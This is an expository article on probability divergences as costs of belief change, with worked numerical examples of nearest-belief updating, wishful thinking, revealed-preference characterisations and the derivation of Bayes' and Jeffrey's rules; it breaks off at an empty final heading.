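# Divergences between probability measures as costs of changing a belief

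## What does it mean to put a price on changing a belief?

A divergence is a function that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Statisticians and information theorists developed most of the common ones to compare distributions. Economists and philosophers have since used them in many theories where an agent starts with one belief, may end up with another, and incurs a nonmonetary cost that grows with the divergence between the two. Depending on the theory, this cost represents inertia, a preference for accuracy, or how seriously a cautious person takes an unlikely alternative. The theories usually claim only that people behave as if they incurred the cost.

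### Beliefs as points

A belief assigns a probability to each of a finite set of states, exactly one of which is true, and the probabilities add up to one. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) gives the example of a patient considering a treatment, with three states: no improvement, partial improvement and complete improvement. With two states, a single number determines the belief, so the possible beliefs form a line segment. With three, they form a triangle. Each corner is certainty about one state, and the centre is the belief that all three are equally likely. Mathematicians call the segment, the triangle and their higher-dimensional counterparts simplexes.

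The reference belief q is one point in this figure and the new belief p is another. Often q is what the agent thought beforehand, but it can also be an objective frequency, an estimate from similar past cases or an expert's opinion. Information limits which points p can be. For example, if the patient's doctor reports that the treatment brought some improvement in 80% of earlier cases, the beliefs that agree with the report form a segment across the triangle, parallel to one of its sides. Unless q is already on that segment, the patient has to move to a point that is, and a cost of moving can determine which one.

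A divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise. A metric, which formalizes the ordinary idea of distance, must also be symmetric, so that the distance from p to q equals the distance from q to p, and satisfy the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A divergence may break either condition or both. The terminology is loose, however. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) uses the term "distance function" and requires only that the function have its unique minimum at the reference belief.

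If a cost violates the triangle inequality, an agent can sometimes lower the total by changing its belief in several steps. Suppose the cost of moving from a reference belief q to a new belief p is the squared distance, the sum over states of (p − q)². Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) in one step costs 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the agent stops halfway, at (0.65, 0.35), and that becomes the new reference belief, each step costs 0.045 and the total is 0.09. With ten equal steps, the total is 0.018. An agent that could reset q after every small step could therefore reach any belief at a total cost close to zero, so this kind of cost constrains the agent only while q stays fixed.

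### Where the cost enters

Theorists use the cost in three main ways:

- An agent who learns something incompatible with q moves to the cheapest belief that fits the information, the p with the smallest D(p‖q) among those still allowed.
- An agent who would enjoy believing something weighs that appeal against the cost, and picks the p that maximises E_p[u] − θ·D(p‖q), where E_p[u] is the expected utility of an action under the belief p and the penalty weight θ sets how much a unit of divergence hurts.
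- An agent who distrusts q imagines an opponent who distorts the belief to make a plan look bad but has to pay for the distortion, and so values the plan at the minimum over p of E_p[u] + θ·D(p‖q).

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid build a theory of choice on the nearest-belief rule, which for many costs includes Bayes' rule as a special case. The philosophers Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, defend a version of the rule as a norm of "epistemic conservativity", which says that an agent should respect the evidence and otherwise stay as close as possible to their earlier beliefs. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, model the trade-off between a belief's cost and its appeal, where the cost represents the agent's preference for accurate beliefs. Dominiak and colleagues credit the general form of the imagined-opponent model to 2006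 work by Maccheroni and co-authors on decision makers who dislike unknown odds.

The size of the cost matters much less under the nearest-belief rule than in the other two settings. Someone looking for the admissible belief with the lowest cost needs only a ranking, so doubling or squaring every cost doesn't change the choice. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, such an agent's choices identify the cost only up to a strictly increasing transformation. When a cost is weighed against utility, its size matters, and θ sets the rate at which one is traded for the other.

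### Two families

Most of the costs in this literature belong to one of two families. An f-divergence looks at the ratio p/q in each state, feeds it into a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the results using q as the weights:

D(p‖q) = Σ q·f(p/q)

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, trace the family to 1960s work by Csiszár and by Ali and Silvey. Such a sum is never negative because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). The ratios p/q, weighted by q, average to Σ p = 1, so the average of f(p/q) is at least f(1), which is zero. If f is also strictly convex at 1, the sum is zero only when p = q.

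Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f(t) does not change the divergence, because the added terms sum to zero over the states. This is why some authors write relative entropy with f(t) = t·ln t and others with f(t) = t·ln t − t + 1. The longer form makes every state's contribution nonnegative, whereas with the shorter form a state whose probability falls can contribute a negative amount, and only the total is guaranteed to be nonnegative.

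A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ of the whole belief. Draw the tangent to φ at q, follow it to p, and measure how far φ has risen above it:

D(p‖q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q)·(p − q)

Here ∇φ(q) is the slope of φ at q. Because φ is strictly convex, it lies above its tangent at q everywhere except at q itself, so the gap is positive unless p = q. The family is named after Lev Bregman, who studied how to minimise convex functions under linear constraints (*Bregman Voronoi Diagrams*, 2007).

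Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, work through the two examples that matter most for beliefs. If φ is the sum of p², the gap is the squared distance. If φ is the sum of p·ln p, which is entropy with its sign reversed, the gap is relative entropy. Both are easy to check for a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), because both functions are lowest at the even belief, where the tangent is flat, so the gap equals the rise in φ. The sum of squares rises by 0.18, from 0.5 to 0.68, and negative entropy rises by 0.193, from −0.693 to −0.500.

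Relative entropy belongs to both families. Squared distance is only a Bregman divergence, and it treats rare states differently from an f-divergence. Suppose one state's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and another's from 0.50 to 0.51. Squared distance assigns 0.0001 to each change. The chi-squared divergence divides each squared change by the initial probability q, so it assigns 0.01 to the rare state and 0.0002 to the common one, fifty times less. Choosing between these measures requires deciding whether doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance is a bigger change of belief than raising an even chance by one percentage point.

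### Six costs for one move

The table gives divergences for two moves from the reference belief (0.5, 0.5), one to (0.8, 0.2) and one to certainty, (1, 0). Sums are over the states, and "abs" means absolute value.

| Cost | Formula | f(t) | To (0.8, 0.2) | To (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | Σ p·ln(p/q) | t·ln t | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Reverse relative entropy | Σ q·ln(q/p) | −ln t | 0.223 | infinite |
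| Chi-squared | Σ (p − q)²/q | (t − 1)² | 0.36 | 1 |
| Hellinger (squared) | Σ (√p − √q)² | (1 − √t)² | 0.103 | 0.586 |
| Squared distance | Σ (p − q)² | none | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Total variation | ½·Σ abs(p − q) | ½·abs(t − 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For instance, the relative entropy of the belief (0.8, 0.2) with respect to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.8·ln 1.6 + 0.2·ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. If the new belief is certain, one outcome has probability 0, and the calculation uses the usual convention that 0·ln 0 = 0.

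Total variation is the only one of the six that is a metric as it stands. It also has the plainest meaning: the largest change in the probability of any event, which here is the first state's gain of 0.3. The square roots of the Hellinger cost and of squared distance are metrics too. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, note that some texts use "Hellinger distance" for the root and others for the square. A drawback of total variation is that it is convex but not strictly convex. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) costs 0.1, and moving to (0.8, 0.2) costs 0.3. Moving to the belief halfway between those two, (0.7, 0.3), costs exactly their average, 0.2, whereas a strictly convex cost would be below the average.

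The costs in the column for (0.8, 0.2) have no common unit, so it means nothing that chi-squared is nearly twice the relative entropy. The value of a single cost also depends on the convention used. Banerjee and colleagues take logarithms to base 2, which changes the relative entropy from 0.193 to 0.278. Sason and Verdú leave out the factor of one half in total variation and would report 0.6, while *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) keeps it, which gives 0.3. *Transport f divergences* (2025) puts an extra half into the squared Hellinger distance, which changes it from 0.103 to 0.051.

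A penalty weight θ can be interpreted only if we know which divergence it multiplies. Suppose a bet is worth 10 units of utility in the first of two states and nothing in the second. Changing one's belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) raises the bet's expected utility by 3, from 5 to 8. With θ = 10, the penalty for this change is 1.93 under relative entropy and 3.6 under chi-squared. A wishful agent would therefore prefer the new belief to the old one under relative entropy, but not under chi-squared.

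Some of this disagreement is only a difference of scale, and for very small moves nearly all of it is. *Transport f divergences* gives the limit. As p approaches q, an f-divergence with a smooth f approaches chi-squared multiplied by half the curvature of f at 1. That factor is a half for relative entropy and its reverse, and a quarter for the squared Hellinger cost. (Total variation is excluded because its f has a kink at 1.) Dividing by these factors makes all four costs agree about tiny changes. The move to (0.8, 0.2) then costs 0.36 under chi-squared, 0.385 under relative entropy, 0.411 under Hellinger and 0.446 under reverse relative entropy, which are fairly close. For the move to certainty, the rescaled costs are 1, 1.386, 2.343 and infinity, in the same order. Rescaling cannot remove these larger differences, and the choice among the four costs matters most far from the reference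 belief, near the edges of the simplex.

### Which belief comes first

The two relative entropies differ only in the order of the two beliefs, which determines which extreme beliefs have infinite cost. Relative entropy is infinite when p gives positive probability to a state that q rules out. Reverse relative entropy is infinite when p rules out a state to which q gives positive probability, as happens in a move to certainty. Any f-divergence can be reversed by replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t), which exchanges the two beliefs. For chi-squared, the exchange raises the cost of the move to (0.8, 0.2) from 0.36 to 0.5625.

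Authors do not agree on the order or on the names. *A Lower Bound on Arbitrary f-Divergences in Terms of the Total Variation* (2009) notes that both versions of relative entropy are called Kullback-Leibler divergence, and Gibbs and Su give a similar warning about chi-squared. *Equivalence of the Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization* (2024) uses "reverse relative entropy" for what Eva and colleagues call "inverse Kullback-Leibler" and Burgh and Melo call "Burg entropy". Burgh and Melo's list of formulas gives Burg entropy as Σ q·log(p/q), which has the wrong sign, since it would give −0.223 for the move to (0.8, 0.2) and a divergence cannot be negative. The function f they list beside it gives the correct formula.

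The name "KL" is most likely to mislead in the two papers by Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid. They put the reference belief first, so their KL is reverse relative entropy, and what they prove about it need not hold for the cost that most other authors call KL. Suppose the reference belief q is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the agent learns that the first state is at least as likely as the second. The nearest belief by reverse relative entropy is (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), which splits the joint probability of the first two states evenly and leaves the third unchanged. The nearest belief by relative entropy is about (0.339, 0.339, 0.322), so the third state gains probability even though the agent learned only how the first two compare.

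## Why should the cost be strictly convex and zero only at the reference belief?

Relative entropy, chi-squared and squared distance are all strictly convex in the new belief and zero only at the reference belief q. Neither property implies the other. Total variation is zero only at q but is not strictly convex. The squared distance from the uniform belief is strictly convex but is zero at q only if q is uniform.

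### A free starting point

If some other belief had a lower cost than q, an agent would have a reason to leave q before learning anything. Dominiak and colleagues therefore call the requirement that q have the lowest cost a "simple coherence property". One of the costs in their 2023 paper violates it as written. To model people who underreact to information, they apply an f-divergence to a distorted prior, for example after raising each prior probability to the power 0.8. If q is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the belief with the lowest cost is about (0.56, 0.36, 0.08), so the agent would move towards equal probabilities without any new information. To repair the cost, one has to lower its value at q separately.

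Because the cost is lowest at q, the agent also stays at q whenever q already fits the information. If a patient puts the chance of improvement at 65% and a doctor says it is between 60% and 70%, the patient stays at 65%. In the model that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) fits to experimental data, advice that agrees with the prior likewise leaves it unchanged. This is a substantive assumption, because a Bayesian who knew how the doctor decides what to report might learn something from the statement and change their estimate.

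The value zero is mostly a convention, since adding the same constant to every cost would not change which belief is best. With this convention, staying at q has zero cost, so an agent who stays there values a plan at its expected utility under q.

### At most one best belief

Strict convexity guarantees uniqueness. Suppose information confines the agent to a convex set of beliefs, one that contains every mixture of its members, and suppose two different beliefs in the set share the lowest cost, c. Their midpoint is in the set too. By strict convexity it costs less than ½c + ½c = c, which contradicts the assumption that c was the lowest cost. So there is at most one cheapest belief. (If the set is closed and the cost continuous, there is also at least one.)

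Nearly the same argument works when the agent weighs the cost against utility. Suppose two different beliefs both maximise E_p[u] − θ·D(p‖q). Expected utility is linear in p, so at the midpoint it equals the average of the two expected utilities. The penalty is strictly convex, so at the midpoint it is below the average of the two penalties. The midpoint therefore does better than either belief, which contradicts the assumption that both were best. The same argument with the signs reversed proves that a cautious agent's imagined opponent has at most one most damaging belief.

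The first proof fails for sets that are not convex. Dominiak and colleagues mention a medical calculator that gives a heart disease risk of 9% or 17%, depending on a risk factor. If a patient who doesn't know the factor starts at 13% and uses squared distance, the two answers are equally far away. The model needs a separate rule to break such ties, and their 2025 paper adds one.

Strict convexity is more than the nearest-belief rule needs for a unique answer. It is enough that whenever two different beliefs have the same cost, some mixture of them costs strictly less. But this weaker condition no longer guarantees uniqueness once utility enters. Suppose there are two states, q gives them even odds, and the cost is √x, where x is the amount by which the first state's probability has changed in either direction. The cost rises with distance from q, so any interval has a unique lowest-cost belief.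 But if a bet pays 10 units of utility in the first state and nothing in the second, and θ is about 7.07, then staying at even odds and becoming certain of the first state are equally good, and both are better than anything in between.

This example goes wrong because each further step costs less than the one before. If the cost is strictly convex and zero at q, going halfway to another belief costs less than half as much as going all the way, so each further step costs more than the one before. An agent whose gain is proportional to the move can then settle at an intermediate belief.

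### Small moves and large ones

The second-order expansion of f around 1 explains why smooth f-divergences all approach multiples of chi-squared for small moves:

f(t) ≈ f(1) + f′(1)·(t − 1) + ½·f″(1)·(t − 1)²

Put t = p/q, multiply by q and sum over the states. The first term vanishes because f(1) = 0. The second becomes f′(1)·Σ(p − q), which is zero because both beliefs add up to one. Only the third is left:

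D(p‖q) ≈ (f″(1)/2)·Σ (p − q)²/q

For relative entropy, f″(1) is 1, so the approximation is half of chi-squared. For a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49), this formula gives 0.0002, which matches the exact relative entropy to seven decimal places. For the move to (0.6, 0.4), the formula gives 0.020 and the exact value is 0.0201. The gap is larger for the move to (0.9, 0.1), where the formula gives 0.320 and the exact value is 0.368.

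The derivation assumes that f has a positive second derivative at 1, which strict convexity does not guarantee. The function (t − 1)⁴ is smooth and strictly convex, but its curvature at 1 is zero, so small moves have an even lower cost. The result also does not extend to Bregman divergences in general. Squared distance, for example, is also quadratic but does not divide by q, so it differs from the f-divergences on rare states however small the move.

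Under a quadratic cost, the first small step has almost no cost. In the example above, a move ten times as large has about a hundred times the cost. The gain from believing in a bet grows in proportion to the move, so for a small enough move the gain exceeds the cost, however large θ is. A wishful agent with a smooth cost therefore never stays exactly at q if it cares which state is true. For the same reason, a cautious agent's opponent always distorts the belief at least slightly.

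How far the agent changes its belief depends on the marginal cost of changing it further. If the agent starts from even odds between two states, and their current probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the marginal cost of raising p₁ under relative entropy is ln(p₁/p₂). This grows without limit as p₂ approaches zero, so no finite stake makes the agent certain. Under half of chi-squared, the marginal cost is 4·(p₁ − ½), which never exceeds 2. When the cost is multiplied by θ, a bet that pays more than 2θ in the first state and nothing in the second is therefore enough to make the agent certain.

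### Kinks and inertia

Total variation differs near q because the first small step away from q costs as much as any later step of the same size. Moving probability ε from one state to another costs ε, so a wishful agent gains from the move only if the second state's utility is higher by more than θ. The agent therefore moves all the probability out of states whose utility is more than θ below the best, and none out of states less than θ below it.

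For example, let the reference belief q be (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and let the states give utilities of 10, 6 and 0. With θ = 12, the agent keeps the belief q. With θ = 5, the agent moves all the probability on the worst state to the best state, so the belief becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). With θ = 3, the agent becomes certain of the best state. When the incentive to change the belief is weak relative to θ, the belief stays exactly at q, which never happens with a smooth cost.

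Total variation also doesn't always give a unique nearest belief. Suppose the same agent learns that the first state has probability at least 0.5. The additional 0.3 can come from the second state, the third or both, and the cost is 0.3 in every case. The beliefs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) and all their mixtures are therefore equally near.

The lack of strict convexity causes the ties but not the inertia, which comes from the kink at q. Adding relative entropy to total variation makes the cost strictly convex but leaves the kink. An agent with this cost always has a unique best belief, which stays at q as long as the best and worst states differ by no more than θ.

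A fixed cost for any change of belief, however small, would also produce inertia, but it makes the total cost jump at q, so the total is not convex there. Adding a fixed cost to relative entropy makes an agent whose stake slowly grows stay at q for a while and then jump, whereas adding a kink makes it leave q gradually. Evidence that people skip small updates would therefore count against a smooth cost, but not by itself against a strictly convex one.

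### An all-or-nothing cost

*Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) uses a cost with neither property. The cost is zero if the ratio p/q is at most 1/(1 − α) in every state, and infinite otherwise. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's optimism. With α = 0.5, the agent can increase the probability of any state up to twofold at zero cost, but any larger increase has infinite cost.

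A wishful agent with this cost raises the probability of the best outcomes as far as the limit allows, leaving none for the worst. Suppose a gamble has ten equally likely outcomes worth 1 to 10. With α = 0.5, each of the top five gets probability 0.2 and the bottom five get zero, so the agent values the gamble at 8 instead of 5.5. When outcomes vary continuously, the agent gives those below the α-quantile probability zero and multiplies the density of the rest by 1/(1 − α). It then ranks actions by the average of their best outcomes, called the superquantile. This average approaches ordinary expected utility as α approaches 0 and the best possible outcome as α approaches 1.

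Burgh and Melo use this to explain a taste for gambles with a long upper tail. In one example, two actions have the same mean, −1/3, but the best fifth of outcomes averages 0.404 for the first and 0.230 for the second, so an agent with α = 0.8 chooses the first. An agent who compared only the 80th percentiles would choose the second, by 0.122 to 0.106, because the percentile doesn't depend on how good the outcomes above it are. They also consider a firm that must pay k to enter a market where the profit shock averages zero. A firm with undistorted beliefs stays out, but a wishful firm enters if the average of the best shocks exceeds k. If the shock is uniform between −10 and 10, a firm with α = 0.5 would pay up to 5.

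The stakes do not affect how far such an agent distorts its belief. The penalty weight θ has no effect, because multiplying zero or infinity by it changes nothing. Multiplying or dividing every utility by a million also leaves the belief unchanged. This is hard to accept as a general account of wishful thinking, since a difference of a penny between outcomes would be enough to make someone rule out the worse half of them. If all outcomes are equally good, the theory does not predict any particular belief, because every belief within the limit has zero cost.

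The table compares this cost with the others for an agent who starts from even odds and faces a bet that pays 10 in the first state and nothing in the second. Each entry is the probability the agent ends up giving to the first state. The table uses half of chi-squared, which has the same curvature at q as the two relative entropies, and sets α = 0.25 in the threshold cost.

| θ | Half of chi-squared | Relative entropy | Reverse relative entropy | Total variation | Threshold |
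|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.813 | 0.777 | 0.740 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.910 | 1 | 0.667 |

The three smooth costs are almost impossible to tell apart when θ is 20 or more. When θ is 2, they give the second state probabilities of 0, 0.007 and 0.090, and these differences matter a great deal if the agent is deciding whether to insure against that state.

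### Can observed beliefs reveal strict convexity?

Dominiak and colleagues (2023) study an agent who learns events, that is, statements that the true state belongs to some set E. An observer infers the agent's beliefs from the bets it prefers after each event. The agent follows the nearest-belief rule if each new belief minimises some fixed function over the beliefs that give E probability one. The function must have its unique minimum at the reference belief q and a unique minimum for each event, but it need not be convex or continuous. They prove in their first theorem that any behaviour that fits such a function also fits a continuous, strictly convex one, so the agent's bets cannot rule out strict convexity.

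The underreacting agent described earlier is an example. When it learns that the first state is false, it gives the second a probability of 0.826, where Bayes' rule would give 0.875. If it also keeps q when it has learned nothing, the distorted cost must be adjusted separately at q, which leaves a jump there. By the theorem, some strictly convex cost without a jump leads to the same beliefs.

The proof borrows from the theory of consumer choice. If a consumer buys one basket when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that if the preferences revealed by a finite record of purchases at various prices satisfy a consistency condition that excludes certain cycles, some concave utility function explains all the purchases. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, call the fact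 that concavity requires no further condition "one of the more curious features" of the result. Afriat's function consists of flat pieces, so the basket the consumer bought may be only one of several that are equally good. *Testing Strictly Concave Rationality* (1987) shows that under a stronger no-cycles condition, some continuous and strictly concave utility function makes each purchase the only best one.

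An event plays the role of a budget, and the beliefs compatible with it are the baskets to choose from. By adopting one of these beliefs, the agent reveals that this belief is closer to q than all the others. Some patterns of updating are then impossible for any cost. Suppose an agent with belief q would become certain of 1 on learning that the state is 1 or 2, certain of 2 on learning that it is 2 or 3, and certain of 3 on learning that it is 1 or 3. Certainty of 1 would have to be closer to q than certainty of 2, certainty of 2 closer than certainty of 3, and certainty of 3 closer than certainty of 1. Dominiak and colleagues exclude such cycles with an axiom called Dynamic Coherence, which they take from earlier work by Pietro Ortoleva.

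The budgets here are faces of a simplex, not the sets that ordinary prices create, so the proof needs an extension of Afriat's theorem. *Axioms of Revealed Preference for Nonlinear Choice Sets* (Matzkin, 1991) provides one. Matzkin's earlier working paper, *Nonparametric Tests of Maximizing Behavior Subject to Nonlinear Sets*, mentions consumers who face progressive taxes as an application. The extension requires that the options outside each budget form a convex set. This holds for events, because if two beliefs both leave some probability outside E, so does any mixture of them. The theorem then gives a strictly concave function that the agent's beliefs maximise, and the negative of this function is the strictly convex cost.

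The result is less surprising given how few observations there are. Three states allow only seven nonempty events. One gives no information, and three contain a single state, which determines the belief. That leaves three beliefs to explain, one for each two-state event. If q gives every state positive probability, and each of these beliefs gives positive probability to both states in its event, no cycle can arise and a strictly convex cost always fits. In this setting, neither strict convexity nor the existence of a cost restricts the beliefs further.

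### What richer information adds

Other forms of information can reveal that a cost is not convex. Suppose someone at 50% hears that the probability is between 60% and 90%, and adopts the midpoint, 75%. Under any convex cost with its only minimum at 50%, the person would move to 60%, the nearest admissible belief. A cost that dips at 75% could explain this one choice, but no cost could explain a habit of choosing midpoints. If the same person would move to 70% on hearing "between 60% and 80%", then 70% and 75% would each be available when the person chose the other. The earlier theorem does not apply here because the probabilities outside an interval lie on both sides of it and do not form a convex set. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012), in *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets*, make the corresponding point about consumers and derive conditions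 that test for convex preferences when budgets have general shapes.

Such observations test whether the agent's ranking of beliefs is convex, not whether the cost is. Dominiak and colleagues (2025) allow information to be almost any set of beliefs, including a set of only two. If an agent learns that one of two beliefs is correct and adopts the first, the first is at least as close to q as the second. Observing enough of these choices determines the whole ranking, but nothing more about the cost. A strictly increasing transformation of the cost preserves the ranking but can destroy strict convexity. For example, the squared distance is strictly convex and its square root is not, but both give the same nearest belief in every case.

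The opposite repair is not always possible. In *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, Reny (2014) shows that any consistent record of purchases, even an infinite one, fits a quasi-concave utility function (one whose ranking is convex). But he also constructs infinite records that no concave function fits. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem because finitely many states have only finitely many events.

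An observer can learn more by assuming a particular form for the cost. If the cost is assumed to be an f-divergence, a result in the 2025 paper determines it up to scale, provided there are at least four states, or three states and q is not uniform. Squaring or otherwise transforming an f-divergence generally gives a function that is no longer a sum of separate terms for each state, so the assumption rules out most transformations. The paper gives an example of two beliefs that distinguish agents with different costs. Both agents start from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and learn that the truth is either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Under reverse relative entropy, the second belief is slightly closer, at 0.02383 against 0.02412. Under half the squared Hellinger cost, the first is closer, at 0.00593 against 0.00609.

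### When the size of the cost matters

Once the agent weighs the cost against utility, an increasing transformation of the cost can change the belief the agent chooses. In the earlier bet, which pays 10 in the first of two equally likely states, an agent with θ = 20 and squared distance as the cost raises the first state's probability to 0.625. With the square root of that cost, which ranks all beliefs in the same order, the agent stays at 0.5, because the square root has a kink at the reference belief, where the squared distance is smooth.

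For the same reason, people's reported beliefs at different stakes can reveal the size of the cost. In the two-state example, a wishful agent with a smooth cost shifts its belief until θ times the marginal cost equals the payoff of the bet, unless it reaches certainty first. An observer who varies the payoff can therefore trace the slope of θ·D over the range of beliefs that the agent reaches. Since D is zero at q, the slope determines θ·D itself over that range. The observer cannot recover θ and D separately, because doubling D and halving θ leaves their product unchanged.

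Strict convexity is also observable here. If the cost is continuous and strictly convex, the belief changes continuously as the payoff grows. If the cost has a dent, the belief jumps across it at some payoff. Replacing the dent with a straight line would produce the same jump, so an observer can distinguish a strictly convex cost from these two but cannot tell the two apart. All of this requires people to report their beliefs because, as Burgh and Melo point out, choices alone cannot distinguish a wishful agent from one who maximises expected utility with a different utility function.

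## Which costs lead an agent to Bayes' rule?

Strict convexity allows at most one nearest belief, but it doesn't determine which one. Suppose q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the agent learns that the first state is false. Bayes' rule keeps the other two states at their old odds of 3 to 2, so the new belief is (0, 0.6, 0.4). An agent who minimises relative entropy, chi-squared or the Hellinger cost moves to this belief. An agent who minimises squared distance, which is also strictly convex, moves to (0, 0.55, 0.45).

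An agent who follows Bayes' rule on learning an event E gives probability zero to every state outside E and divides the probability of every state inside E by q(E), the probability that q gives to E. Philosophers call this conditionalising on E. Until we discuss zero-probability events below, we assume that q gives every state a positive probability.

### Conditionalising as the cheapest move

Every f-divergence with a strictly convex f and a finite f(0) leads to Bayes' rule. The proof uses Jensen's inequality again. If a belief p gives E probability one, the ratio p/q is zero in each state outside E, so each of those states contributes q·f(0) to the cost. These states together contribute (1 − q(E))·f(0) whichever such p the agent picks, so only the states inside E affect the choice.

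Inside E, the weights q/q(E) add up to one, so Jensen's inequality applies to them:

Σ_E (q/q(E))·f(p/q) ≥ f(Σ_E (q/q(E))·(p/q)) = f(1/q(E))

The last step holds because p adds up to one over E. Multiplying by q(E) and putting back the states outside E gives a lower bound on the cost:

D(p‖q) ≥ q(E)·f(1/q(E)) + (1 − q(E))·f(0)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on p. Bayes' rule attains this bound because it makes p/q equal to 1/q(E) in every state of E, and Jensen's inequality is an equality when all the ratios are the same. If f is strictly convex, no other belief attains the bound, because the inequality is strict whenever two of the ratios differ.

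Conditionalising on E costs exactly this bound, which depends only on how probable E was. The bound is −ln q(E) for relative entropy and 1/q(E) − 1 for chi-squared. In the example, where q(E) is 0.5, these are 0.693 and 1. Moving to (0, 0.55, 0.45) would cost slightly more, 0.698 and 1.021. Under squared distance, moving to that belief costs less than moving to the Bayesian one, 0.375 compared with 0.38.

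Total variation shows what can happen when f is not strictly convex. Its f has a kink at 1, so the cost is zero only at q. But f is a straight line above 1, and the ratios inside E average 1/q(E), which is more than 1. Jensen's inequality therefore holds with equality for every belief that doesn't lower the probability of any state inside E. In the example, any belief that gives the second state a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 has a cost of 0.5. All these beliefs minimize the cost, and Bayes' rule gives just one of them.

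### When ruling out a state costs infinity

Reverse relative entropy has f(t) = −ln t, so every belief that rules out a state has infinite cost. An agent who learns an event must rule out states, and so has no nearest belief. Dominiak and colleagues (2023) mostly avoid this problem by using functions that are finite at zero. One of their examples replaces ln t with ln(at + b), where a and b are positive, and leads to the Bayesian posterior after any event.

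It isn't enough to leave the excluded states out of the sum, though that would be a more direct repair. With f(t) = −ln t, the shortened sum for (0, 0.6, 0.4) is 0.5·ln 0.5 = −0.347. The shortened sum for certainty of the second state is lower, at 0.3·ln 0.3 = −0.361. The agent would therefore rule out the third state only because doing so removes its term from the sum.

In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak and colleagues repair the cost so that it leads to Bayes' rule after every event to which q gives positive probability. They pass the shortened sum through an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, then subtract the number of states to which p gives positive probability. A belief that gives positive probability to more states always costs less, and the sum matters only when comparing beliefs with equally many such states. The agent therefore gives positive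 probability to every state in E and conditionalises. The repaired cost is discontinuous at the boundary of the simplex.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed evidence that changes the probability of an event without making the event certain. Suppose an agent learns only that E has probability α, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Applying Jensen's inequality once inside E and once outside it gives

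D(p‖q) ≥ q(E)·f(α/q(E)) + (1 − q(E))·f((1 − α)/(1 − q(E)))

If f is strictly convex, only one belief attains this bound. It multiplies the probability of every state inside E by α/q(E) and of every state outside E by (1 − α)/(1 − q(E)), which is Jeffrey's rule. Since f(0) doesn't appear, reverse relative entropy works here without modification. Letting α approach 1 recovers Bayes' rule.

In the treatment example, let q be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for no, partial and complete improvement. If the doctor reports that the treatment helped 80% of similar patients, the new belief is (0.2, 0.48, 0.32). The relative entropy of this move is 0.193, the same as for the two-state move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The odds between partial and complete improvement don't change, so the cost is the same as if they were a single state.

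All f-divergences with a strictly convex f also give the same result when the agent learns only that a probability lies in an interval. Suppose the doctor reports that the chance of improvement is between 60% and 70%. The bound given above is smallest at α = q(E) = 0.5 and grows as α moves away from it. The agent therefore applies Jeffrey's rule with α = 0.6, the end of the interval nearest 0.5, which gives (0.4, 0.36, 0.24). Other kinds of information can lead agents with the same q but different f-divergences to different beliefs.

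Before Dominiak and colleagues, several authors had derived both Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule by minimising various divergences. Jeffrey's rule can also be justified without a cost. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, treat it as valid when the states divide into groups and the agent's conditional probabilities within each group are the same before and after the change. In one of their examples, each of three trials results in 0 or 1. If the agent thinks both before and after the change that the order of the results is irrelevant, all sequences with the same number of ones stay equally likely, and the agent only has to decide how probable each number of ones now is. If exactly two ones now has probability 0.3, each of the three sequences with two ones gets 0.1.

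For Diaconis and Zabell, someone has to judge that the evidence leaves the odds within each group unchanged. An agent who minimises an f-divergence keeps those odds automatically. This is reasonable if "80% improved" is all the patient learned. If the doctor also sounded delighted, the tone may be evidence that the improvements were complete, and the patient would be wrong to leave the odds at 3 to 2. Minimising the cost cannot correct for evidence the patient leaves out when turning what the doctor said into a set of allowed beliefs.

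The result of Jeffrey's rule can also depend on the order of the reports, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever of two compatible events the agent learns first. Suppose the patient hears that improvement has probability 0.8, and then that complete improvement has probability 0.5. Applying Jeffrey's rule twice gives about (0.147, 0.353, 0.5). Hearing the reports in the opposite order gives about (0.2, 0.218, 0.582). In each case the second update changes the probability set by the first report. An agent who imposes both reports at once moves to a third belief, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Which of these beliefs a theory predicts depends on whether it resets q after the first report.

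### Why squared distance changes the odds

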